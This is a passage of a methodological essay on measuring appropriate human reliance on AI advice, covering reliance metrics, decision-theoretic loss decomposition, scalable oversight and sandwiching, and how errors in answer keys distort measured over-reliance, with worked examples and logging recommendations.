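# Measuring Appropriate Reliance on AI When Nobody Can Check the Answers

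## What appropriate reliance is and why measuring it needs the right answer

Appropriate reliance on AI means following a system's output when that improves a decision and departing from it when it does not. The idea comes from earlier research on workplace and industrial automation, where operators had to decide when to leave a task to a machine. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004) traced many of automation's problems to people failing to rely on it appropriately. Doctors who read scans with a model's help and programmers who use generated code now face the same difficulty. Accepting wrong AI output is over-reliance, known in automation research as misuse. Rejecting correct output is under-reliance, or disuse.

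Both definitions depend on whether the AI was right or wrong, so a study of reliance needs an answer key, meaning some record that settles which it was. Unlike exam questions, much of the work people now give to AI systems has no answer key. Looking at what researchers measure when they have a key is the easiest way to see what they lose without one.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is what a person does with a system's output, which an observer can record. Much of this research uses Lee and See's definition of trust, in which a person trusts a system when they expect it to help them reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Trust and reliance often occur together, but Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank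 adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general and reject one particular recommendation. People also rely on a system for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as saving time, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

"Calibrated" means different things when applied to trust and to reliance. Calibrated trust matches the system's actual trustworthiness, a usage that *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) credits to Lee and See. For example, someone has calibrated trust if they believe that a model gets eight questions in ten right and it does. Calibrated reliance concerns how the person behaves from case to case, accepting the output often when it is good and rarely when it is bad.

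Having the first does not guarantee the second. Suppose the person with the accurate belief accepts 80 of the model's 100 answers, picked at random. The acceptance rate equals the model's accuracy, but on average this person accepts 16 of the 20 wrong answers and rejects 16 of the 80 right ones. Part of what is missing is what Lee and See called specificity, which *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains as how finely trust distinguishes between particular capabilities and situations.

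Researchers therefore learn little about reliance from trust questionnaires. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues against the common habit of reporting one overall trust score, because calibration is a relation between a person's judgements and a system's capability. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, found that 20 also collected subjective ratings, and concluded that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely appropriately. Researchers also confuse trust with reliance when they measure behaviour. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), they measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. That count measures reliance, but judging whether the reliance was appropriate also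 requires knowing which predictions were right.

### Answer, advice, answer

The standard experiment is modeled on research into how people take advice from other people. A participant first answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer, sometimes with an explanation, and keeps or changes their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this sequence, or a longer version of it, in 20 of their 22 studies. The first answer matters most because, if participants see the advice straight away and agree with it, nobody can tell whether it persuaded them or matched what they already thought.

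Scoring each step as right or wrong gives eight combinations, here with Schemmer and colleagues' names for them and the counts from an invented run of 100 questions with two options each:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Name | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | 15 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | 10 |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | 9 |
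| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | 6 |
| right | right | right | (excluded) | 45 |
| right | right | wrong | (excluded) | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | (excluded) | 15 |
| wrong | wrong | right | (excluded) | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues exclude the four combinations in which the advice confirms the person's first answer. When all three answers match, it is impossible to tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. When the final answer differs from the other two, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that "reliance" is the right word. Older scoring includes these combinations. In the traditional view that Raees and Papangelis describe, a mistake that the person and the AI shared from the start counts as over-reliance. Counting those mistakes would raise the number of over-reliant trials in this example from 6 to 21. Two studies can report very different over-reliance for the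 same behaviour, so a reader should check which rule each one used.

From the four remaining rows Schemmer and colleagues compute two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = trials with correct AI reliance ÷ all trials with a wrong first answer and right advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = trials with correct self-reliance ÷ all trials with a right first answer and wrong advice

In the example, RAIR is 15 ÷ (15 + 10) = 0.60, and RSR is 9 ÷ (9 + 6) = 0.60. A perfect score is 1 on both. The two need to be read together, because a person who always accepts the advice gets an RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never accepts it gets the reverse. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the same design to language models and also combines the two measures into one by dividing the rate of following correct advice by the rate of following wrong advice. In the example, this ratio is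 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the person follows wrong advice as often as correct advice.

The person's accuracy is less impressive. Their first answers were right on 60 trials, the AI's on 70, and their final answers on 45 + 15 + 9 = 69. The advice helped a good deal, but the person would have done slightly better by accepting it every time. That would have given 70% accuracy, which is the deference baseline. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the label "appropriate reliance" for results that beat both the person alone and the AI alone, so this result narrowly misses it.

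Without the answer key, the researcher has only a log of 40 disagreements and 21 switches to the AI's answer. The same log would give RAIR and RSR values of 1 if the AI was right on exactly those 21 occasions, and values of 0 if it was right on exactly the other 19. The researcher needs the right answers to sort trials into rows before computing either ratio, and a mistake in the key puts trials in the wrong row. Numerical tasks have the same problem, because weight of advice measures how far people move towards the AI's estimate but not whether they should have moved.

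Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 people, each of whom judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. The highlights raised RAIR from 30% to 39%, a difference right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, while RSR stayed near 70%. Average trust ratings were 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the change.

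The 30% may not be the severe under-reliance the researchers took it for. To collect enough wrong advice, they had selected reviews so that the AI, normally 86% accurate, was right on only half of them. Its advice was therefore no better than chance, while participants working alone were right about 55% of the time. Someone who always ignored the AI would have had an RAIR of zero without losing any expected accuracy.

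### When good advice fails

The problem comes from grading each choice by its outcome, which Fok and Weld (2023) call outcome-graded reliance in *In Search of Verifiability*. They give the example of two identical loan applications. The AI makes the same prediction for both, but one borrower defaults and the other repays. By this standard, a loan officer who accepted both predictions relied appropriately once and inappropriately once. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which accepting the AI's recommendation is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person.

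Suppose that when the officer and the AI disagree about a certain type of applicant, the AI is right nine times in ten. An officer who follows the AI in 100 such cases will be wrong in about ten, and outcome grading will count those ten as over-reliance. But the officer had no way to tell those ten from the rest, and overruling the AI every time would have corrected ten decisions and made ninety wrong. Following the AI was therefore the right policy in all 100 cases. Outcome grading can also reward luck, because an officer who overrules the AI on a whim and happens to be right gets credit for correct self-reliance. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, conclude that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information a person had when deciding.

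Whether reliance is appropriate therefore depends on the information available to the person. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err on snowy landscapes. A beginner who knows only that the setting usually works is right to leave it on, while an experienced photographer who recognises the snow problem should override it.

### Separating a wrong belief from a poor choice

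*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a measurement. It starts from two failures that ordinary scoring treats as one. Suppose a diagnostic model is right nine times in ten, but a doctor believes it is right only half the time and so keeps her own diagnoses. Her choice is reasonable given her false belief. A colleague knows the true figure and keeps his own diagnoses anyway. Both look like under-reliance in the data. The first doctor needs to see the model's track record, whereas her colleague already knows how accurate the model is and may need better incentives or an interface that makes him engage with the advice.

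The framework compares real participants with an imaginary rational decision-maker. This figure sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each source is right in cases of that sort, and must choose between the two. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which someone goes with the AI:

reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's first answer)

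Reliance on the AI is appropriate when it matches the rational decision-maker's level. A participant who relies on the AI more than that over-relies, and one who relies on it less under-relies. This defines over-reliance by a pattern of choices, so a single unlucky decision doesn't count.

Guo and colleagues then measure the shortfall in payoff, which can be money or points. In the same 100 trials, suppose each correct answer earns one point, some questions concern short documents and others long ones, and nothing else indicates who is likely to be right. Of the 40 disagreements, 24 involve short documents, and the AI is right in 20 of those. The other 16 involve long documents, and the AI is right in only 5.

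- Always using the better single source, the AI, earns 70 points. Guo and colleagues call this the rational baseline.
- The rational decision-maker follows the AI on short documents and the person on long ones, for 45 + 20 + 11 = 76 points and a reliance level of 24 ÷ 40, or 60%. This is the rational benchmark.
- The actual participant followed the AI in 21 disagreements, a level of 52.5%, and earned 69.
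- A rational decision-maker restricted to 21 acceptances would use them all on short documents and could expect 74.

The participant fell seven points short of the best attainable score. They lost two of those points (76 − 74) by following the AI too rarely, which is the reliance loss, and the other five (74 − 69) by following it in the wrong cases, which is the discrimination loss. Urging this participant to accept more advice would address only the reliance loss, the smaller of the two. To make studies comparable, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between baseline and benchmark, which is six points here.

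These losses do not measure beliefs directly. Discrimination loss can arise because a person misjudges the AI's chances of being right on a case or because they misjudge their own, and Guo and colleagues leave separating the two to future work. Even so, the method changed the interpretation of earlier experiments. Bansal and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that explanations failed to help people with law-school admission questions because they encouraged over-reliance. The reanalysis found that participants did accept the AI's answers too often, but this caused little of the loss, most of which came from misjudging which ones to accept. In an older hotel-review study by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers, so the experiment had very little chance of showing people and AI doing better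 together than apart.

Researchers can compute the reliance level without knowing the right answers, but they need those answers for everything else in the framework. They have to compare answers with the truth both to assign points and to establish how often each source is right, which the rational decision-maker is assumed to know. The framework is less demanding than RAIR and RSR in one respect, because researchers need right answers for a representative set of cases but never have to judge a particular choice to be a mistake.

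When the cases are free text, however, nearly every one is unique, so a benchmark computed directly from the data relies on hindsight by treating each outcome as something the rational decision-maker could have foreseen. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting figure as an upper bound and group similar cases to get a lower one. Their main results use the upper bound, and they report that the grouped version supports the same conclusions.

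### Three reasons an answer may be missing

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) stress in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that measures of how well people and AI perform together are available only after the fact. They add that if the truth were available when the person decided, the AI's prediction would be redundant. A study can still use these measures if the right answer is available before the analysis. It may not be, because nobody knows it yet, finding it costs too much, or experts dispute it.

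A forecast is an example of a question whose answer nobody knows yet. In January an analyst puts the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates by June at 40%. An AI system puts it at 75%, and the analyst moves to 65%. No amount of expertise or money can establish in January whether the bank will cut. The answer becomes known in June at no cost, but a single outcome reveals little about the quality of the advice, because an event with a true probability of 75% fails to happen one time in four. Guo and colleagues' example, predicting whether a defendant will be re-arrested, is also a forecast.

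For a large code change, the obstacle to knowing the right answer is cost. An AI agent might rewrite parts of 300 files, and an engineer might approve the result after reading for an hour. The change either contains a serious security flaw or it doesn't, and a team with several weeks could probably find out, but few studies could pay for that on every trial. Running the software's tests is cheaper but only catches failures that somebody thought to test for. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known published work on how human reviewers could keep pace with the code and experiments that automated AI research produces in bulk.

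Suppose an AI assistant reads a set of experiments and concludes that a new training method makes models more honest. Two competent specialists can study the same results and disagree about whether that follows, and more time or money may not resolve their disagreement. This difficulty runs throughout work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they study proxies such as evaluations of honesty and then have to judge what the results imply. AI-generated solutions may also involve arguments that humans cannot evaluate. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about conceptual research, where the available check is people thinking about it, which is comparatively weak. If a study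 uses one specialist's opinion as its answer key, a participant may have an RAIR of 0.8, while the same behaviour scored against the other specialist's opinion may give 0.3.

Real tasks mix these obstacles. The 300-file change may contain a bug that takes a lot of work to find and also use a design that senior engineers disagree about. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the usual reliance metrics assume a known truth and a yes-or-no verdict, and that open-ended work with language models rarely offers either, since a person may sensibly keep one paragraph of an answer and discard the next. Anyone planning a study has to decide which obstacle applies to each question, because a remedy for one may not work for another. For example, waiting will not settle a dispute between specialists, and a panel of specialists cannot report next June's interest rate.

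### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight, a research problem in AI safety, faces the same obstacle. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the challenge of overseeing AI systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Amodei and colleagues (2016) had earlier defined it as the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively when training a model. Much of the work concerns training, where people supply labels, rewards or critiques. Once a system is in use, however, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, and that is a decision about reliance.

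*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states that an oversight method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed. Testing whether a method meets this requirement means comparing the overseer's verdicts with the right answers. But if the system outperforms everyone available, the researcher may be no better able to know those answers than the overseer was. The overseers' confidence cannot substitute for the right answers, because human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias*.

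Bowman and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing tasks on which a model knows more than the participants but less than specialists, a design known as sandwiching. The participants cannot easily be certain that any of their decisions is correct. At the end, specialists judge the decisions, or the researchers compare them with an existing set of answers.

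## How a faulty answer key distorts the result

Answer keys can contain errors because specialists and the people who compile the answers make mistakes. A study that uses a faulty key counts some good decisions as bad and some bad ones as good, and these errors do not cancel out. When the AI is usually right, a small share of wrong entries in the key can double the reported over-reliance.

### The arithmetic for yes/no questions

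Four numbers are enough to work out the size of the distortion:

- a = the probability that the AI's answer is right
- e = the probability that the key is wrong, which is the same whether the AI is right or wrong
- h1 = the share of right AI answers that people accept
- h0 = the share of wrong AI answers that people accept, which is the true rate of over-reliance

To measure h0, a researcher collects the cases in which the AI's answer differs from the key and calculates how often people accepted it. On a yes/no question, such a case can arise because the AI is wrong and the key is right, which has probability (1 − a)(1 − e), or because the AI is right and the key is wrong, which has probability a·e. If both are wrong, they match, and the AI's mistake passes as a correct answer. People accept the real AI errors at rate h0 and the falsely marked ones at rate h1, so:

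measured over-reliance = [(1 − a)(1 − e)·h0 + a·e·h1] ÷ [(1 − a)(1 − e) + a·e]

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time, the answer key is wrong 5% of the time, and people accept 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 questions, the AI gets 500 wrong, and the key is correct on 475 of those. The AI gets the other 9,500 right, but the key is wrong on 475 of them. The researcher therefore sees 950 apparent AI errors, half of which are real. People accept about 143 of the real errors and about 451 of the right answers that the key contradicts. The researcher would conclude that people accept 62.5% of wrong answers (594 of 950), when the true rate is 30%.

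The distortion equals the share of apparent AI errors that are really errors in the key (here one half), multiplied by the gap between how often a person accepts right answers (h1) and how often they accept wrong ones (h0). It is therefore largest for people who are best at telling good answers from bad. Someone who accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one would get an over-reliance score of 50%. Someone who accepted answers at random would get an accurate score.

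A faulty answer key also distorts comparisons between groups. If a training course cut the true over-reliance rate from 30% to 10%, the measured rate would fall only from 62.5% to 52.5%, so the course would look half as effective as it was. If a new interface raised people's acceptance of right answers from 75% to 95% and changed nothing else, measured over-reliance would rise by ten points, making a real improvement look like harm.

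The faulty key barely changes measured under-reliance. People in the example reject 5% of right answers, and the researcher would measure 5.2%, because the AI's many correct answers far outnumber the few mislabelled ones. The yes/no format also makes little difference. If questions have so many possible answers that a wrong AI and a wrong key never give the same one, measured over-reliance is 61.7% instead of 62.5%.

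### Why the problem grows as models improve

A better model makes fewer real errors, but the answer key contains as many mistakes as before. Mistakes in the key therefore make up a growing share of what looks like AI error. On yes/no questions, that share reaches half when the AI's error rate equals the key's. The table keeps people's behaviour fixed, with a true over-reliance of 30%, and changes only the AI's accuracy and the quality of the key.

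| AI accuracy | Apparent AI errors that are key errors (key 5% wrong) | Measured over-reliance (key 5% wrong) | Measured over-reliance (key 1% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 37.1% | 31.5% |
| 90% | 32% | 50.9% | 35.4% |
| 95% | 50% | 62.5% | 40.5% |
| 99% | 84% | 84.5% | 62.5% |

An answer key that was good enough for studying a 70%-accurate classifier may be useless for studying a current language model on the same questions. A researcher who repeated the study with each new model could also report that over-reliance was steadily rising when people's behaviour had not changed.

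*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Haolin Guo, 2026) measures this effect directly in image recognition. It uses the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs that other researchers have since relabelled by hand. By one relabelling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. That share rises to 28% among the images on which a single older classifier was marked wrong, and to 61% among the 1,892 images on which all 66 classifiers in one group were marked wrong. A second relabelling put the last figure at 69%, but the two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images, so these percentages are approximate. Requiring all 66 classifiers to miss an image is stricter than requiring one excellent classifier to miss it, but earlier research that Guo cites found that roughly half of the top models' remaining mistakes on ImageNet were not genuine mistakes.

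Choosing extra cases on which the AI fails, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their hotel reviews, does not remove the problem. Suppose a researcher takes 50 cases marked right and 50 marked wrong from the pool of 10,000 questions above. The AI appears to be 50% accurate on this set, but about 25 of its 50 "errors" are correct answers, so its real accuracy is about 75%. The share of false "errors" depends on the AI's accuracy on the original pool.

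### Errors that the key and the AI share

The formula assumes that the key's mistakes are independent of the AI's. If the key repeats the AI's mistakes, it hides over-reliance instead. Suppose the AI again gets 500 of 10,000 questions wrong, and the key contains the same wrong answer on 400 of them but is right everywhere else. Mistakes that the people who compiled the key missed are likely to be plausible, so say that participants accept 35% of those 400 and only 10% of the other 100. They then accept 150 of the 500 wrong answers, so the true over-reliance rate is 30%. The researcher can identify only the 100 errors on which the key is right, and measures a rate of 10%. The 140 accepted mistakes that the key repeats count as appropriate reliance, and the 260 that participants correctly rejected count as under-reliance.

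The simplest way for an AI and an answer key to share errors is for developers to train the AI on the same labels that researchers later use as the key. The two can also share errors because they draw on the same source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a test of five models on 59 questions whose answers differ between a published text and its official correction. The models committed to one version in 127 answers, and 57 of those gave the erroneous version. For example, all five answered that an EU regulation did not require a certain test for plastics in contact with food, which matches the original text but not the correction. An answer key compiled from the uncorrected text would contain the same error.

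An answer key built from a vote among several models is especially vulnerable to shared errors. According to *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), models trained on overlapping data develop the same blind spots, so when one gives a plausible wrong answer, others often do too. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight AI-generated answers to a medical question all agreed, the answer was wrong 13.4% of the time on the exam questions in MedQA and 79% of the time on the much harder MedXpertQA. A vote is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where researchers most need a substitute for a known answer.

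A real answer key can contain both shared and unrelated errors, so a researcher who has not examined the key cannot tell whether measured over-reliance is too high or too low.

### One experiment scored with two keys

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same human decisions against two answer keys. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students without medical training judged whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student did this once alone and once with an AI classifier, in random order and at least four weeks apart. The AI session followed the usual sequence, in which students answered, saw the AI's verdict with a confidence score and a heatmap, and then gave a final answer. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on 35 of the 50.

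That count of 35 used the labels from the public repository that supplied the images. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted grade 0 as healthy and grades 2 to 4 as diseased. Grade 1 is too doubtful to count as either, so they had selected only images with clear repository labels, 25 healthy and 25 diseased. For the second key, a radiologist and two trainee radiologists graded the images without seeing the repository's labels, the AI's verdicts or the students' answers, and settled disagreements by discussion. They graded 23 of the 50 images as 1. They also moved five images from healthy to diseased and none the other way.

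The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the repository's labels, and this improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.002). When they were scored against the panel's grades, on the 27 images the panel could classify, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%. This smaller gain was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178), although a secondary test detected a small effect. The higher percentages are less impressive than they look, because calling all 27 images diseased would have scored 77.8%.

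The gain shrank mainly because the 23 doubtful images were excluded. Under the repository's labels, seeing the AI's verdict had added 7.7 points of accuracy on those images and only 2.5 points on the other 27. The AI had been trained on other images in the same repository, and on the doubtful cases it moved students towards the repository's labels. Baltay and colleagues also kept all 50 images and counted the 23 doubtful ones first as healthy, then as diseased. The AI's benefit was not statistically significant either way.

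Measured over-reliance was 15.6% with the repository's labels on all 50 images. Removing the 23 doubtful images lowered it to 11.4%, because those images had produced more than their share of apparent over-reliance. Replacing the repository's labels with the panel's grades for the remaining 27 lowered it to 7.8%. These are percentages of all trials with AI, including those in which the AI was right. The formula above divides by wrong AI verdicts only, and by that measure over-reliance fell from 52% to about 35%.

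The five images that the panel relabelled from healthy to diseased account for all of the second step. The AI had called three of them diseased, so 101 acceptances of that verdict no longer counted as over-reliance. It had called the other two healthy, in agreement with the repository, so 51 acceptances changed from appropriate reliance to over-reliance. If the panel is right, the wrong key inflated over-reliance on the first three images and hid it on the other two, where the AI made the same error. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI and the repository shared errors more generally in this set. The AI agreed with the repository on 17 of the 28 images whose label the panel disputed and on 18 of the other 22.

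Some conclusions reversed. When the researchers excluded the doubtful images, every remaining case of over-reliance was a student accepting the AI's failure to spot disease, but when they counted those images as healthy, most cases (247 of 354) were students accepting a false alarm. The students had also taken personality tests. Extraverts were less accurate under the repository's labels, but under the panel's grades the association between extraversion and accuracy changed sign and was no longer significant.

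Baltay and colleagues warn that neither key is known to be correct. They call the panel's grades "a competing expert reference, not a demonstrated improvement". Before discussion, the panel's agreement on the five grades was only slightly better than chance (0.181, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The panel also gave higher grades on average than the repository did, so its members may simply have had a lower threshold for calling a knee diseased. The experiment is small, and students are a poor guide to how clinicians behave, but it shows that the choice between two expert-made keys can decide whether an AI system appears to help.

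### Keys written by experts

A benchmark can contain many flawed problems even in mathematics, which is less ambiguous than knee X-rays because a question has a definite answer that its author can work out in advance. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, contains original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the corrected version, released in June, revised 135 problems and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. This count covers flaws of any kind, which may include bad wording as well as wrong answers, so it is not an estimate of e. But a researcher who had used the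 original version as an answer key would have had no warning of these flaws.

*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller collection of research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, who could read and discuss one another's submissions. An AI-assisted review then led to 12 questions being reworded and three removed. Authors still had to correct four answers while models were attempting the final 100 questions, and three of those corrections matched the answers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The model solved 88 questions under the corrected key. Under the old key, it would have appeared to fail 15, three of them only because the key was wrong. Anyone who had trusted the model on those three would have been counted as over-reliant.

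### When the record measures something else

An answer key without clerical mistakes can still be the wrong standard. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, point out that decision-makers usually care about something nobody can observe directly, such as whether a defendant is a danger to society. AI systems instead predict a recorded outcome, such as re-arrest, and studies then use that same outcome to decide whether the AI was right.

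Young defendants are more likely to be re-arrested, so risk-scoring systems often rate them as high-risk. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they regard youth as a reason for leniency. If such a defendant is later re-arrested, a study that uses re-arrest as its answer key counts the AI as correct and the judge as under-reliant, although the judge was weighing culpability as well as the chance of another arrest. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool for screening reports of child abuse predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. Social workers have said they override it partly because they are trying to judge whether the child is in danger now.

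Decisions also change the records. Suppose a social worker investigates a family that the tool rated low-risk, and the investigation prevents abuse. The child stays at home, so the low-risk rating looks correct and the worker's decision to override it looks like a mistake. Other decisions leave no record of the outcome. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, so a study cannot score a loan officer's decision to reject an application that the AI favoured.

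Guerdan and colleagues worry that a manager who reads that staff are under-relying on a tool may press them to follow it, even though they were right to pursue a broader goal. Their argument rests on known cases, and they do not estimate how often this happens. But anyone can defend a bad override afterwards by appealing to a goal that the records do not capture. A study can guard against that by defining a good decision before collecting data, and by asking participants for their reasons when they overrule the AI.

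### Checks to run before trusting a key

Researchers can test whether an outcome is the right answer key before they collect any data. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) recommends the Oracle Test, a thought experiment in which researchers imagine an AI that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and ask what concerns would remain about following it. If a social worker would still hesitate to follow a perfect predictor of foster-care placement, placement is an inadequate answer key. When the records hold several related outcomes, such as hospital admissions and repeat referrals, researchers can also check whether a model that predicts one predicts the others.

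A researcher should also find out who wrote the answer key, what sources they used, and whether the developers trained the AI on those answers or sources. For public benchmarks, others may already have done part of this work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a series of reviews in which Epoch AI audits the quality of existing benchmarks.

The most informative check is to have qualified people answer some of the questions again without seeing the key or the AI's answer. They should cover every case in which the AI and the key disagree, or a random sample if there are too many. In the 10,000-question example that means at most 950 cases, and the result gives the share of apparent AI errors that are really key errors, without estimating e for the whole set. It helps to sort the faults they find by type, because a wrong answer in the key can be corrected, but an ambiguous question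 has no single right answer. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* separates ambiguous questions, wrong answers and grading faults, such as a program that rejects "4.00" because the key contains "4".

Other models can help find suspicious entries in an answer key. Yue and Vance ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve, and the models were right in 61 of them. But the method missed 51 of the 85 key errors that an earlier expert review had found.

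An AI auditor can go further by judging the key directly. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 examined the key's answers to medical questions without seeing what other models had said, and a second reviewer tried to defend each answer it flagged. On 94 questions, all twelve tested models had failed and at least eight had chosen the same alternative. The auditor's objection survived on 59 of these. Such an auditor may make the same mistakes as the models under study, so people still need to confirm its findings.

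Checking only the disagreements would miss every error that the AI and the key share, so the reviewers also need a random sample of cases where they agree. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if reviewers check 300 agreements and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. In the example, the AI and the key agree on 9,050 questions, so about 90 shared errors could remain.

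Researchers should report results for doubtful cases separately. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored three radiologists on chest X-rays against the majority verdict of five others. The three averaged about 95% accuracy where the five had been unanimous and 63% where they had split three to two. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so on the split cases researchers can barely tell good judgement from guessing. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend breaking results down by how far the experts agreed. Researchers should also score their data under each reasonable treatment of the doubtful cases, as Baltay and colleagues did, and say which conclusions change.

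Recovering the true over-reliance by using the formula in reverse requires an estimate of the key's error rate, and the result is very sensitive to that estimate. For the study above that measured 62.5%, an estimated error rate of 5% gives the true figure of 30%, but 4% gives 41% and 6% gives 12%. Reviewers would need to re-check a random sample of several thousand questions to tell these error rates apart. A smaller sample can only narrow the true over-reliance to a range.

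## Recording what people do with AI output

Researchers can decide whether the AI was right by waiting for outcomes, planting errors or convening experts, but with any of these methods they also need a record of what the person thought and did. Although they can improve an answer key years after a study ends, they cannot recover what a participant believed before seeing the advice unless they recorded it at the time.

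### What to log

For each decision, a study should record:

- the person's first judgement, before they see the advice, as a probability where the question allows one
- the advice exactly as it appeared, with any explanation or stated confidence, because the same model may answer differently next time
- the final judgement, on the same scale as the first
- the checks the person made in between, such as opening a source, running the code or asking a colleague
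- the time they spent on each stage

Asking people for probabilities reveals influence that true-or-false answers miss. Suppose someone thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true, the AI calls it true, and the person moves to 95%. Their answer is "true" both times, so Schemmer and colleagues' scheme would exclude the trial, even though the person is now much readier to act on the statement. Researchers can also use probabilities to score a forecast once the outcome is known.

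Asking people for a first judgement can change their behaviour. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) cites earlier work in which making people engage with a task before they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. Participants may therefore look more careful in a study than they are at work. To estimate this effect, researchers can skip the first judgement on a random share of questions and see whether people's final answers agree with the AI more often on those.

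### Switch fraction and weight of advice

Ibrahim and colleagues describe two common measures that researchers can compute from this record without an answer key. The switch fraction is how often people drop their own first answer for the AI's:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ questions on which the AI and the first answer differ

This is the same as Guo and colleagues' reliance level, which was 52.5% in the earlier example. Dividing by all 100 questions instead of the 40 disagreements would give 21%, so researchers need to state which denominator they used.

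Weight of advice applies to numerical answers, including probabilities:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

A forecaster who starts at 40%, sees advice of 70% and moves to 60% has given the advice a weight of (60 − 40) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.67. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway to it, and 1 means they adopted it.

The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first judgement. If the AI says 42% and the forecaster moves from 40% to 45%, the weight is 2.5, and if the AI also says 40%, the weight is undefined. Researchers should decide how to treat such cases before they collect data. They should also report the spread of weights, because an average of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice or that half the participants adopted it and half ignored it.

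The choice of scale also matters for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Someone who moves from 90% to 95% after seeing advice of 99% has a weight of 0.56 in percentage points. The weight is 0.31 on the log-odds scale, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which stretches differences near the extremes.

Some of the movement may not come from the AI's advice, because people also revise their answers when they think again. A study can measure this by asking for a second judgement on some questions without showing the advice. If forecasters who start at 40% move 5 points towards the AI's forecast of 70% without seeing it, only 15 of the 20 points in the example come from the advice, and its weight falls to 0.5.

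These measures show whether a new interface, a training course or a more confident tone changes how much people rely on AI, but not how much they should rely on it. A weight of 0.67 may be too low if the AI has a far better record on similar questions, and too high if its only source is a news article the forecaster has also read.

### Long outputs

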